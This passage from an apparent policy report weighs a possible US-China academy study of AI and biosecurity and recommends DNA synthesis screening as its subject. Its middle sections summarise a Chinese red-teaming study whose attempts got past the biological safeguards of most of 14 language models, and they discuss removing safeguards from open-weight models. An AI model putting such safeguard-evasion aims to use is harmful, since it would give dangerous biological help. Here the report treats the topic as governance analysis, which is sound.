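Lawyers objected that a public university cannot promise to destroy records whenever a foreign partner asks. Chip Roy, a Republican congressman from Texas, wrote to Le Duc in July asking whether anyone had used the clause. He pointed out that UTMB had received more than $2.5 billion in grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which require recipients to keep their records.

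That month, UTMB admitted that the clause was "poorly drafted" and might conflict with state law. UTMB said in its statement to U.S. Right to Know that its laboratory had never destroyed records, that its Chinese partners had never asked it to, and that the partners had never done joint research on coronaviruses or shared grant money. UTMB had written the same clause into agreements with institutes in Harbin and Kunming, although the Kunming institute had apparently not signed. UTMB ended all the agreements that contained the clause.

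No evidence has emerged that anyone used the clause to hide anything, but a few careless lines did much to discredit years of ordinary safety training because they seemed to confirm critics' suspicions. A joint study would also need a confidentiality agreement, since its members might handle information hazards. They would be wise to write it assuming that a hostile reader will one day see it, and to require both sides to keep full records, even of what they do not publish.

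### The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

Nobody has established where the virus came from. The main possibilities are that people caught it from an infected animal, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, or that it escaped during research, perhaps at WIV. Many virologists who have published on the question favour an animal origin, because early cases clustered around a market that sold live wild animals. People who suspect a laboratory origin point out that WIV studied related viruses in the same city, and that China has withheld early records.

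US intelligence agencies have disagreed about the origin of COVID-19. In 2023 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards an animal origin, while the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory origin. The CIA, which had been undecided, said in January 2025 that a research-related origin was more likely, but with low confidence. In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization found that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without data that China had not provided. The White House has endorsed the laboratory explanation, and the Chinese government rejects it.

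The dispute remains unsettled, but it has had consequences. In September 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from receiving federal money for ten years, after the institute failed to hand over records US officials had requested. The wider limits on federal money for biology in China came later.

The argument was still going on in June 2026, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released another set of papers. The index of *18 June 2026 Release of COVID-19 Documents* (2026) lists 67 items, including intelligence officials' emails, scientific papers and two American diplomatic cables about WIV. One item is a report of an NAS meeting on the coronavirus in February 2020, but no title mentions the dialogue with China. The release seems to be more about how American officials handled the question than about what the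 academies did in Wuhan.

### Insight, safety and misplaced trust

Defenders of the dialogue can argue that it let Americans see inside Chinese laboratories and helped make them safer. The best record of what a visitor could learn comes from a visit outside the dialogue. In late 2017 Ping Chen, who ran the China office of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, toured the Wuhan BSL-4 laboratory. *Summary on China’s Bio-safety Protection Level 4 (P4) laboratory*, her notes on the visit, describes the layout of the building and what a technician told her. The technician said that the staff had to learn everything from scratch and relied on colleagues who had trained abroad, and that the government had given them permission to study Ebola but would not let them import the virus.

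The U.S. Embassy Beijing's cable *China Opens First Bio Safety Level 4 Laboratory* (2018), which later became famous, contains much of the same information. The embassy sent it on 19 January 2018, the day after the Galveston workshop ended. The cable reported a serious shortage of trained staff, said that Galveston was reportedly helping to train technicians, and passed on a wish for more American help.

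People have read the cable in opposite ways. David Feith, a former State Department official, told a House subcommittee that Washington had ignored a prescient warning (Feith 2023, in *Investigating the Origins of COVID-19, Part 2*). The South China Morning Post pointed out that neither this cable nor a later one expressed safety concerns about coronavirus research in the BSL-4 laboratory. Both points are fair, because the embassy described a shortage of skilled people at the laboratory, which is a safety problem, but did not predict an accident. The shortage is also a good argument for the training that Galveston gave.

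It is less clear whether the training made WIV safer. Le Duc and Yuan wrote that they had succeeded in passing on good practices, but they were judging their own work, and no outside inspector seems to have checked. Much of the exchange concerned the BSL-4 laboratory, whereas Shi has said that her group did its coronavirus research in BSL-2 and BSL-3 laboratories. An American who toured the BSL-4 laboratory could therefore still have known little about the coronavirus research, which later mattered most.

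Critics argue, with some evidence, that the dialogue made a secretive institute look trustworthy. U.S. Right to Know (2022) published a statement that Le Duc drafted in May 2019 to support a joint research proposal. In it, he called the proposal the result of "many years of collaboration" between Galveston, the NAS and WIV, using the academy's name to recommend the partnership. Feith also recalled a call in March 2020 on which experts assured American officials that China's virology laboratories had robust safety programmes. He could not name the experts, so it is unclear whether any had taken part in the dialogue.

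Feith's most serious charge concerns what the Americans did not know. In January 2021 the State Department said that WIV had carried out secret research for China's military since at least 2017, the year of the Wuhan workshop, and that several of its researchers had fallen ill in the autumn of 2019. WIV has denied that its staff caught the virus. In 2023 US intelligence agencies reported that the illnesses were not evidence for either a natural or a laboratory origin. If the claim about military research is true, visiting American scientists were unlikely to find out by asking their hosts. They did know that the Chinese military was interested in the subject, because the workshop programme listed a speaker from the military's medical research academy, as well as Franz from the US Army's institute.

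Some participants still raised concerns about laboratory safety, though. Relman, one of the American speakers in Wuhan, later criticised an influential scientific paper for dismissing the possibility of a laboratory accident too quickly. Le Duc called the suspicion of Shi unfair in 2020, but U.S. Right to Know found that he later set out how someone might investigate a laboratory leak. In 2022 he joined nearly three dozen scientists in calling for stricter rules on research that could create pandemic viruses.

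The dialogue probably helped with training and gave Americans a modest understanding of how the new laboratories worked. It did not give them a right to see records, samples or the rest of the institute, and the workshops were not designed to. Their access depended on the goodwill of individual Chinese scientists, who could offer little once their government had taken charge. An AI study would be in the same position if one side described its safety tests and the other had no way to check them. Before starting, the members would need to agree which data each side must show the other, and their report would need to state which claims they could not verify.

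### The series since 2020

The National Academies still list the dialogue as "In progress" but give no date for any meeting since the pandemic began. The Harbin workshop is the last that public records confirm. There may have been some contact online. A December 2020 State Department email published by U.S. Right to Know (2024) has a subject line about US-China video calls on COVID-19 in May and June. The subject line does not identify the organiser, so the calls may have had nothing to do with the academies.

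Some experts have suggested ways to resume such work without first settling the argument about Wuhan. Yanzhong Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations spoke during the pandemic at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said that cooperation on biosafety and biosecurity would bring large benefits but face more political resistance than work on travel or medical supplies. He recommended starting with something less contentious, such as the trade in wild animals, and relying more on private bodies such as foundations (CSIS transcript, *U.S.-China Health Security Cooperation*).

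Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, proposed that the two countries take no position on the origin of COVID-19. He argued that either animals or laboratory errors could start another pandemic, whatever happened in Wuhan. A committee on AI and biology could adopt the same rule, since it can study whether AI makes accidents or misuse more likely without agreeing on how COVID-19 began. Leaving WIV out of the discussion entirely would be harder, because it is part of CAS, and an American academy that invites CAS to study biological risk will have to explain that choice at home.

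## Choosing a question both sides can study

If an American academy works with the Chinese Academy of Sciences on biology again, it will have to defend its choice of subject as well as its choice of partner. The question "Does AI make biological attacks more likely?" would be hard to defend because it is too broad for one committee, and because a full answer would draw on secrets that neither government would share.

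A better question would meet three conditions. It has to matter to both countries, or one side will lose interest. Work on it must not give either side a military or commercial advantage. And the committee must be able to answer it without producing knowledge that would help someone do harm. A question can easily meet one condition and fail another. For example, both governments care a great deal about how people remove the safeguards from AI models, but a thorough answer would teach others how to do it.

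### The National Academies' 2025 report

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a study commissioned by the US Department of Defense, is narrower than its title suggests. It assesses biological AI models but not general chatbots, and it considers three things a malicious person might try to do with such a model: design a toxin, make an existing germ more harmful, or design a new virus from scratch.

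According to the National Academies, the AI models of the time could already design and redesign toxins, and a redesigned toxin might pass the checks on DNA orders undetected, but the harm would probably stay local. Making a germ more harmful was more difficult. A model could perhaps predict a few specific features linked to disease severity, but the data were patchy, and severity depends on many interactions between the germ and its host. No model could design a new virus, and the committee knew of no data that would train one to do so. AI also did not necessarily make it easier to produce and test a design.

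A lack of data was a large part of the obstacle. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, works well because its developers could train it on about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades working out. No comparable dataset exists for how viruses behave. Researchers have shared more than 15 million genome sequences of the COVID-19 virus, but the National Academies pointed out that researchers have measured properties such as resistance to antibodies for only a small fraction of them. A model trained on such data can learn patterns in the variants' genomes without learning how the variants behave.

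The committee therefore treated new data as an early warning and recommended an "if-then" strategy. For example, if scientists establish clear links between a virus's genetic sequence and the severity of the disease, then evaluators should test whether AI models can predict severity or design for it. Officials would also set thresholds in advance, and a model that crossed one would trigger a new risk assessment.

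This approach would suit a joint committee, because its members could agree on what to watch for without agreeing on how fast AI will improve. But they would have to direct their advice to different recipients. The American committee gave the task to the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, and a Chinese Academy of Sciences scientist could hardly sign a recommendation to the Department of Defense.

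Collecting the data jointly would be a mistake, because it would give one side an advantage. The National Academies advised US agencies to treat biological databases as strategic assets and called collecting data for AI a national priority for keeping the country competitive. China's Biosecurity Law covers genetic resources, so Chinese officials probably see their own data in much the same way.

The 2025 study has one useful link to China. CISAC, the arms control committee that talks to Chinese scientists, was one of the three National Academies units behind it. CISAC's director, Micah Lowenthal, was on the study's staff, and James Le Duc of the Galveston laboratory was a member of CISAC. A joint study could start with people who know both the subject and the Chinese side.

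### What newer models have changed

The committee's 2025 statement that AI had managed to design only molecules is already out of date. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe how researchers used AI models of DNA to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. The researchers started from a well-known phage rather than designing one from scratch, and phages do not infect people. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has published a case of designing a new human pathogen with AI and confirming that it works. The committee's finding about dangerous viruses therefore still holds on the published evidence.

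Leaving out chatbots now looks like a bigger gap. On eight sets of digital tasks relevant to biosecurity, beginners with a language model were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The gain may be much smaller in laboratory work, where a randomised trial found no significant improvement, although the trial used models from mid-2025. Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, has also designed proteins that attached to their targets in laboratory tests.

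Biological AI models have also spread widely. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. The surveyors examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail, and 61.5 percent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Neither the US nor China could control such tools alone, so they have good reason to share information about them.

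The August 2026 workshop discussed some of these changes. Participants focused particularly on the use of AI to design viruses, and the keynote speaker, Jim Collins of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked as far ahead as 2045. The National Academy of Medicine asked participants to consider what may become technically possible over the next decade and what is plausible in the real world. One session covered who might attempt an attack and the constraints they face.

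A joint committee would do better to study what is technically possible than what is plausible. To judge plausibility, it would need to know which groups want biological weapons and how capable they are, and intelligence agencies hold much of that information.

### Chinese tests of AI models

Chinese researchers have been measuring the danger too. In July 2026 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a government-backed institute outside CAS, published *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*. Its researchers tried to get past the biological safeguards of 14 language models, eight American and six Chinese. On a set of 200 broad requests, the safeguards of ten models, at least four of them American, eventually failed every time. On 100 more specialised requests, the safeguards of three models failed every time.

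These numbers are alarming, but they measure only how often safeguards failed. An AI model helped judge the answers, and an answer that looks harmful may not work. The abstract and introduction are also inconsistent about whether the researchers had any of the designs made in a laboratory, so it would be unwise to rely on that part of the paper.

ChinaTalk argues that leading Chinese models match Western ones on tests of dangerous biological knowledge but have much weaker safeguards. The Shanghai results suggest that companies in both countries have a problem. Because a Chinese institute published the evidence, it is also harder for anyone in Beijing to dismiss the subject as an American worry. The researchers called for tougher testing and for screening of DNA orders, and cited an open letter in which the heads of leading American AI companies asked for mandatory screening.

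However, a joint committee should not repeat this experiment, because the Shanghai team had to build a tool for defeating safeguards. Few American universities would want to justify helping a Chinese institute improve such a tool.

### Where experts expect cooperation to work

Three studies have examined which AI subjects the two countries could discuss or work on together. They used different methods, and none was about academies.

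In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for concerns that both countries had already put in writing. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. Researchers read them in the original languages and marked 430 relevant passages. They then rated how far the two countries agreed about each risk and each way of managing it.

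The American and Chinese documents agreed most strongly on matters such as making AI systems reliable and telling users how they work. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities in general, but "quite strong" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the American documents mentioned more often. A Chinese standards committee included the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard, then removed it from a later draft.

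The two countries also tested for different things. A Chinese state-linked institute included hazardous chemicals among more than 20 items in its safety test, classing them as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. The Americans tested for uplift, meaning how much a model adds to someone's ability to cause harm. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss a chemical and still give substantial help with related steps.

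This study is a good guide to what officials were willing to write in early 2024, but policy has changed since. Most of its American evidence came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has rescinded. In China, the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 lists the danger that AI will make it easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. That description comes from general knowledge and still needs checking against the framework's text. If it is right, Chinese official guidance once again mentions this danger.

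In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) identified four risks of joint research: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or give somebody a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. They then judged four areas of research against those risks.

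Verification and protocols were the easier areas for joint work. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and good practice, and they are easier because both sides can write down what they already know without revealing anything new. Shared infrastructure and the evaluation of models were harder. Bucknall and colleagues say tests for biological and other weapons are likely to touch on national secrets, whereas tests for false or biased answers would not.

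These are the authors' own judgements, based on no survey or experiment, and they don't compare the benefits of each area. The reasoning still gives a joint committee a practical rule, which is to write down good practice before trying to test anything together.

For an article that ChinaTalk published in September 2026, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six people from Track II talks and AI safety organisations. They gave 12 topics for an official AI dialogue separate scores from 1 to 5 for value and for the chance of real progress.

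Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful and gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using AI to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, the leading topics were nuclear risk, the danger from non-state groups, AI that could help people make biological and similar weapons, and biosecurity controls on models.

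Kimmel polled thirteen people, too few for firm conclusions, and found them through his own contacts and referrals. The former officials were all American, so the poll is a poor guide to what Beijing would accept. It does support choosing biology as the subject, but the people who had negotiated with China did not expect a dialogue on it to get far. The academies should probably ask for less in a joint study than the Track II participants would like.

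### Four possible questions

Synthesis screening is the best choice of the four subjects that come up repeatedly in this work. The others are shared terms for risk, common methods for testing models, and safeguards for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Rank | Subject | Does it matter to both countries? | Could one side gain an advantage? | Could the work create dangerous knowledge? |
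|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Synthesis screening | Yes | Slightly, through data on customers and orders | Slightly, if the committee avoids studying ways round the checks |
| 2 | Shared terms for risk | Somewhat | No | Hardly |
| 3 | Common methods for testing models | Yes | Yes, through knowledge of how to get more out of a model | Yes, if the tests use dangerous biology |
| 4 | Safeguards for open-weight models | Very much | Yes, because limits on release would mostly affect Chinese companies | Yes, because researchers would have to try to remove the safeguards |

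### Synthesis screening

A joint committee could ask what minimum checks every maker of custom DNA and RNA in both countries should run, and how each country could show that its makers carry them out. This is narrow enough for one study, and both governments would want the answer because neither wants the next pandemic to start in its country.

China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. That figure counts large and small companies alike, so it is only a rough guide to China's share of orders. But it is high enough that either American or Chinese rules alone would leave a suspicious customer with plenty of other providers.

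Companies with roughly 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity voluntarily screen their orders. Most large providers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members follow a common screening procedure. Its members include the Chinese company BGI, which joined in 2017, and GenScript, which has close ties to China. A joint committee could therefore build on a procedure that companies from both countries have accepted. However, the consortium has no power over companies that stay out, and they can charge less because they skip the checks.

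Neither country has a law that makes every DNA provider screen its orders. Under a US framework of April 2024, agencies that funded life sciences research were to make scientists buy from companies that screened. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in 2025 and promised a stronger one. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have since introduced a bill to require screening, and two members of the House have introduced a narrower version. Both bills were pending when ChinaTalk described them in 2026. In China, Article 63 of the Biosecurity Law requires government departments to monitor the making and transfer of materials that could be used for bioterrorism, and officials could read that as covering DNA orders. A joint study could still influence the rules in both countries.

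ChinaTalk also makes a good political argument for studying DNA screening. A country that screens its own DNA orders is safer whatever the other country does, whereas in arms control a country that keeps its promise while its rival cheats ends up weaker. Each government could therefore act alone and publish evidence that it had done so.

The committee would still have to decide what evidence to ask for. The share of orders that companies screen would be more accurate, but many companies do not want to reveal order data. The share of providers that have passed an outside inspection would be easier to report, though a large number of tiny companies could distort it. Order data could also reveal what a competitor is working on, so the committee should ask for national totals rather than data on individual orders.

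The members can manage the danger of creating harmful knowledge if they are disciplined. They could discuss which DNA orders to check, how short a piece of DNA can be before checking it is pointless, and what proof of identity a customer should provide. They could use lists of dangerous organisms that governments have already published. They should not compile a new joint list of the genetic sequences that make germs harmful, because it would help people who want to cause harm. They also should not test ways of getting past the checks.

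Critics could reasonably object that AI is making screening less effective, because many screening systems rely on similarity to known threats, as Chan and colleagues explain. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory may let people avoid the companies that sell it. Someone could also split an order between companies in different countries, and catching that would require the two sides to share information about suspicious customers.

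These serious weaknesses are good reasons for a study. Customer checks remain useful even when nobody recognises the sequence, and AI may help with both customer and sequence checks. The American committee concluded in 2025 that this use of AI needed more research. Including it would also show sponsors why a study of AI covers DNA companies in such detail.

### Shared terms for risk

A joint list of terms would be the easiest of the four to produce, because it would reveal no secrets and favour neither side. CISAC and its Chinese counterpart have already compiled one for nuclear security.

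The two sides need to agree on what their terms mean. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two governments agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of" helping their companies, but that neither trusted the other to judge intent. He expects similar trouble with AI, because a phrase such as "secure and controllable" can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreigners. In biology, the committee would need to agree on a definition of uplift. It could also define an AI incident, which would help the official dialogue the two governments have agreed to hold.

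A glossary would make people safer only if later work used it, so it ranks second. The best time to write it is in the first few months of a study of synthesis screening, because the members would then find out early if they cannot agree on what counts as a suspicious order.

### Common methods for testing models

Better testing would matter more than a glossary. Studies are hard to compare because some use written questions and others observe people working in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring several abilities separately, including finding information, planning an experiment, carrying it out and recovering from mistakes. They also want separate results for beginners, experts and other groups, since a model may help each group differently.

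Chinese and American scientists could agree on much of this without testing any models. They could set out how to choose the participants, what the comparison group may use, and how to report a result that shows no uplift, which are all ordinary questions of scientific method.

Joint work would become harder once the academies wrote the tests themselves. A good test of dangerous knowledge contains dangerous questions, and someone who wanted to build a harmful model could use it to measure progress. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that methods for getting a model's best performance in a test can improve the model in ordinary use, which would interest companies and armies. A joint study could produce guidelines for testing, but each country should run its own tests on dangerous subjects. This subject ranks third because each side would have to trust the results the other reported.

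### Safeguards for open-weight models

Open-weight models may be the most important of the four subjects, but they are the worst one to start with. Once a company releases a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers, and nobody can recall the copies.

Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. A recommendation to limit releases would so fall more heavily on the Chinese companies, and Beijing might well see it as an attempt to hold China back. Goldsmith suggests that Washington monitor online forums for people working together on dangerous models and not rule out exchanging intelligence with China. Governments might one day manage such an exchange, but an academy should stay away from it.

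The research would also be hazardous. To find out whether a safeguard lasts, someone has to try to remove it. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model of DNA, left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it on such viruses and gave it a modest ability to recognise variants that evade the immune system. This usefully showed that leaving out data is not enough, but a joint committee that went on to compare methods of removing safeguards would show people which one works best.

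Studying how safeguards hinder honest researchers would be safer, because nobody would have to break a safeguard to do it. The National Academies heard that vaccine scientists working on mpox had to wait several weeks to use AlphaFold 3 because its developers had planned to block work on certain viruses. Scientists in both countries could collect such cases and suggest quicker ways to approve legitimate users.

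## Choosing partners, format and meeting place

Once the academies had chosen a question, they would have to decide who should invite whom, what sort of document to write and where to meet. They could deal directly with each other, go through the worldwide network of academies, or build on unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. The unofficial talks have produced the most work on AI and biology, but neither academy has put its name to any of it.

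### The direct route

The Subcommittee on US-China Scientific Engagement, whose main counterpart is the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), is the obvious place to start. According to the National Academies' *Subcommittee on US-China Scientific Engagement*, its 11 members are meant to catalogue current and possible joint activities. They could include a study of synthesis screening in that catalogue without creating a new body.

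So far its discussions have led to the sustainability workshops. To produce agreed findings, the National Academies would have to set up a separate consensus study, which must follow their strict rules.

### How the National Academies set up a consensus study

Staff first agree on the questions with the sponsor and write them into a "statement of task". They also settle how long the study will take and what it will cost, according to a description of the process published by EPA (2016), the US environmental regulator. A governing board must then approve the task, work plan and budget. The National Academy of Engineering says the board often changes the plan and occasionally turns a study down.

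Under the National Academies' *Guidelines for the Review of Reports*, reviewers check that a report answers all of its task and does not go beyond it, so the task's exact wording matters later. If Chinese officials had a question removed at the start, the American members could not quietly bring it back in the final chapter.

Next, the National Academies choose a committee, whose members serve as individual experts and do not represent their employers. The public can comment on the provisional list of members, so members of Congress and anyone else who objected to a Chinese scientist on the list could say so at the start.

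The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2021) bars anyone from serving on a committee if they have a financial interest that the study could directly and predictably affect. Assets worth less than $15,000 don't count. The ban also covers people whose employer has such an interest, so it would normally keep employees of DNA companies, including BGI in China and its American competitors, off a committee on synthesis screening. The National Academies can make an exception if they cannot find anyone else with the same expertise, but they must announce it. Questioning the companies as witnesses would be simpler.

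Members must also declare ties from the past five years to any organisation that has taken a public position on a central issue in the study. A CAS scientist might well have to declare CAS. Such a declaration would not disqualify anyone, but it would put the Chinese members' ties to the state on an American website, where critics could easily find them.

Stricter limits apply to people who work for a sponsor. If CAS shared the cost, its scientists could serve only if they brought unique expertise, had no part in the sponsor's decisions on the subject, and did not appear to compromise the committee's independence. The National Academies says that working scientists at government laboratories often meet these conditions, while senior officials who make policy do not. The committee might therefore be able to include a CAS virologist but not a CAS vice president.

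The National Academies send the committee's draft report to independent experts whose names the committee does not know. Under the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, nobody may release the report to the sponsor or the public until this review is complete, and all drafts stay confidential afterwards. A committee member who still disagrees with the others can publish a dissent.

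### Could one committee satisfy both academies?

The approvals that CAS would need are harder to describe, because no public document seems to set them out for a joint report of this kind. CAS would probably need permission for the research question, the choice of Chinese members, their travel, any data they shared, and the final text. Its own leaders could perhaps approve some of these. But a study of AI and biosecurity would also interest the ministries responsible for science, health, foreign affairs and state security, and CAS cannot overrule them.

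The final text would cause the most trouble, because officials above CAS might ask for changes. The National Academies do not show drafts to their own sponsors during review, and they refuse any agreement that would stop them from following their standards. If an American committee accepted edits from a Chinese ministry, it could not call the result a consensus study.

The National Academies have shared control of a report with a foreign academy before. After He Jiankui's experiment, the National Academy of Sciences, the National Academy of Medicine and Britain's Royal Society set up a joint commission on editing human embryos. Its members came from ten countries, according to the African Academy of Sciences' *A Consensus Study Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing*. An officer from an American academy and one from the British academy chaired an oversight board, which made sure the report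 had outside review. The commission's report, the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), was a full consensus study under all three academies' names.

A CAS officer could sit on a similar board and follow the review from the inside. However, the Royal Society did not need the British government's permission to sign, while CAS would need permission in advance to accept a text that its superiors had not read.

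The academies could reduce the problem by agreeing at the start that CAS may withdraw its name from the final report but may not change the findings. Beijing could then avoid endorsing a report it disliked, and the Americans could publish without accepting political edits. A Chinese member employed by CAS would still be taking a personal risk by signing a report that CAS had abandoned. A single committee could satisfy both academies on these terms, but the arrangement would be demanding for two institutions that have never written findings together on AI.

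The National Academies could more easily appoint one or two Chinese scientists to an American study. They would serve as individuals, so CAS would not have to approve the report, though it would probably have to let them take part. The report would draw on Chinese expertise but would still be American, so Beijing would have little reason to act on it.

### Through the worldwide network of academies

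The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) is a network of 150 academies in more than 100 countries. It has a secretariat in Trieste, Italy, and another in Washington that the National Academies host. A Chinese official who wanted a neutral organiser might prefer to deal with Trieste.

The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) set up a biosecurity working group in 2003 to link scientists with the Biological Weapons Convention. According to its *IAP Biosecurity Working Group*, member academies nominated experts in 2020 for a new group, which now has members from 15 countries, including China, the United States and Russia. Chinese and American scientists can therefore already raise AI and biology there without a special agreement between their academies.

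The IAP has also tried out a format for discussing the subject. Countries in the treaty were considering a scientific advisory body in which a large open group would gather information and a smaller group of experts would examine it. The IAP rehearsed both stages with the US National Academies, using AI as the test topic. An online meeting in November 2023 narrowed down the questions. The IAP then invited 38 participants from 32 countries to Trieste on 27–28 February 2024 (InterAcademy Partnership, *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation*, 2024).

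The participants in Trieste thought AI-designed proteins were immediately relevant to the treaty, because a method that designs drugs could also design toxic proteins. They noted that nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. They suggested a primer for diplomats on what the tools can and cannot do, and a temporary group of specialists to study protein design further.

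They informally endorsed the report but did not try to write recommendations. That was sensible for a two-day rehearsal involving so many countries, but a study of synthesis screening would have to make recommendations. The academies could still copy the two stages, since an online meeting is a cheap way to find out whether both sides want to answer the same question.

### How the Tianjin guidelines reached the world's academies

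The IAP has had more success with a text that began in talks between Chinese and American experts. On 26 July 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Tianjin University's biosafety centre held a meeting in Washington on the safety and security of synthetic biology. More than 100 people came, and the speakers included James Le Duc and David Relman, who had taken part in the academies' Wuhan workshop.

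*Biosafety and Biosecurity in the Era of Synthetic Biology* (Rivers, Cicero and colleagues, 2019) describes a panel on which officials from the Chinese foreign ministry and the US State Department both said that international cooperation was inadequate. China and Pakistan had already proposed a model code of conduct for biologists to the countries in the Biological Weapons Convention. The meeting's organisers welcomed the proposal but thought more work was needed, and planned to meet again in China in 2020.

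After the pandemic began, the two centres and the IAP went on to develop the *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists*, which came out in 2021. The guidelines are voluntary, and institutions can use them when they write or revise their own rules for scientists. INHR says the IAP has endorsed them and calls them a useful precedent for guidance on AI. The IAP has published versions in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish.

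In about two years, an idea that China had promoted became a set of guidelines that the world's academies could support. The Chinese name and the American co-organiser probably helped to win support, the first in Beijing and the second elsewhere. The guidelines were also easy to support because they ask scientists to behave responsibly and do not require any country to open its laboratories or companies to inspection. The IAP has since published a call for the members of the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse the guidelines too, but the members do not appear to have done so.

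The IAP would be a poor choice for the detailed work on synthesis screening. Most of its members come from countries with few or no DNA companies, and a text acceptable to all of them would be too general for companies to use in deciding which orders to check. The IAP would be more useful at the end, when the two academies had a short set of minimum checks and wanted other countries to adopt them.

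### The unofficial dialogues

NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) hold the most regular talks between American and Chinese biosecurity experts. NTI (2024) reported that more than 20 experts met online on 2 April 2024 and spent part of the time defining key terms. They met online again on 14–15 January 2025 and, according to NTI (2025), discussed DNA screening, dual-use research and safeguards for AI in biology. They met in person in Beijing that November.

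The two co-chairs, Jaime Yassif of NTI and Dai Huaicheng of CACDA, then signed NTI's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), which lists seven priorities. The co-chairs call for mandatory checks on DNA orders and customers, in line with each country's laws. This topic is close to the question that would suit the academies best. They also want experts to develop joint standards for overseeing dual-use research, and agree that nobody should create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

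Yassif and Dai concentrated on misuse by non-state groups, so neither government had to feel accused. But their statement only lists priorities. It does not explain what a DNA company should check, or how a government would know the company had done so. An academy study could supply those details, and CACDA's signature suggests that Beijing might tolerate the subject.

The INHR recommendations have broader support but carry less weight. Fourteen organisations endorsed them, including a CAS laboratory, Tianjin University's centre and two other groups based at least partly in China. Working group members took part as individuals, and not all of them necessarily agreed with the whole text. Experts from the Center for a New American Security helped draft it, but the center's policy is not to endorse such documents.

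The recommendation most useful to an academy study is probably that each government name one official contact for technical questions about AI and biology. Otherwise, a joint committee would have to guess which Chinese ministry could answer its questions, and a Chinese member would have the same trouble in Washington.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. They met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai before gathering at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), published by Zhang's institute at Tsinghua University (AIR), contains the resulting statement in Chinese and English.

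The signatories wanted governments to coordinate on mandatory synthesis screening as an immediate priority. They also proposed graded oversight of AI models, based on laboratory biosafety levels, and recommended that leading AI countries each build their own capacity to test models for biological uplift.

An academy committee would have to examine some of the London claims more closely. The signatories wrote that AI systems were putting lower-level biological capabilities within reach of non-experts. Yet for practical work they claimed only that, as of mid-2025, models could help with "some steps of laboratory work". The Chinese translation also repeats the old problem with terms by using *shengwu anquan* for both the "biosecurity" that poorer regions lack and the "biosafety" levels of laboratories.

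The newest unofficial group does more technical work. In August 2026, NTI and Concordia AI, which has offices in China and Singapore, described plans for AI model testers in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States to compare their methods. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the testers will write a common template for reporting results, because two teams can get different scores from the same model by using different settings. They will also compare what each organisation would do about the same finding, which should show whether they disagree about the evidence or about how much risk to accept.

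The members may discuss only public information, and they will not test any models. The organisers do not publish the membership list, so outsiders cannot judge how representative the group is. Even so, the group is already doing most of what a joint academy study could safely do on testing methods, so the academies would be wise to leave that subject to it and use its results.

The same people keep appearing in these efforts. Zhang Weiwen, for example, directs the Tianjin centre, helped lead the 2019 meeting in Washington, and signed the statement on AI and biology from NTI's global forum. Relman and Yao signed it too. Their existing contacts would make it easier to find committee members who trust one another. But a committee drawn only from this circle would mostly repeat what its members had already signed, so it would need some newcomers, such as officials who have enforced export rules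 or people in other industries who run customer checks like those at DNA companies.

### Workshop, parallel studies or a single report

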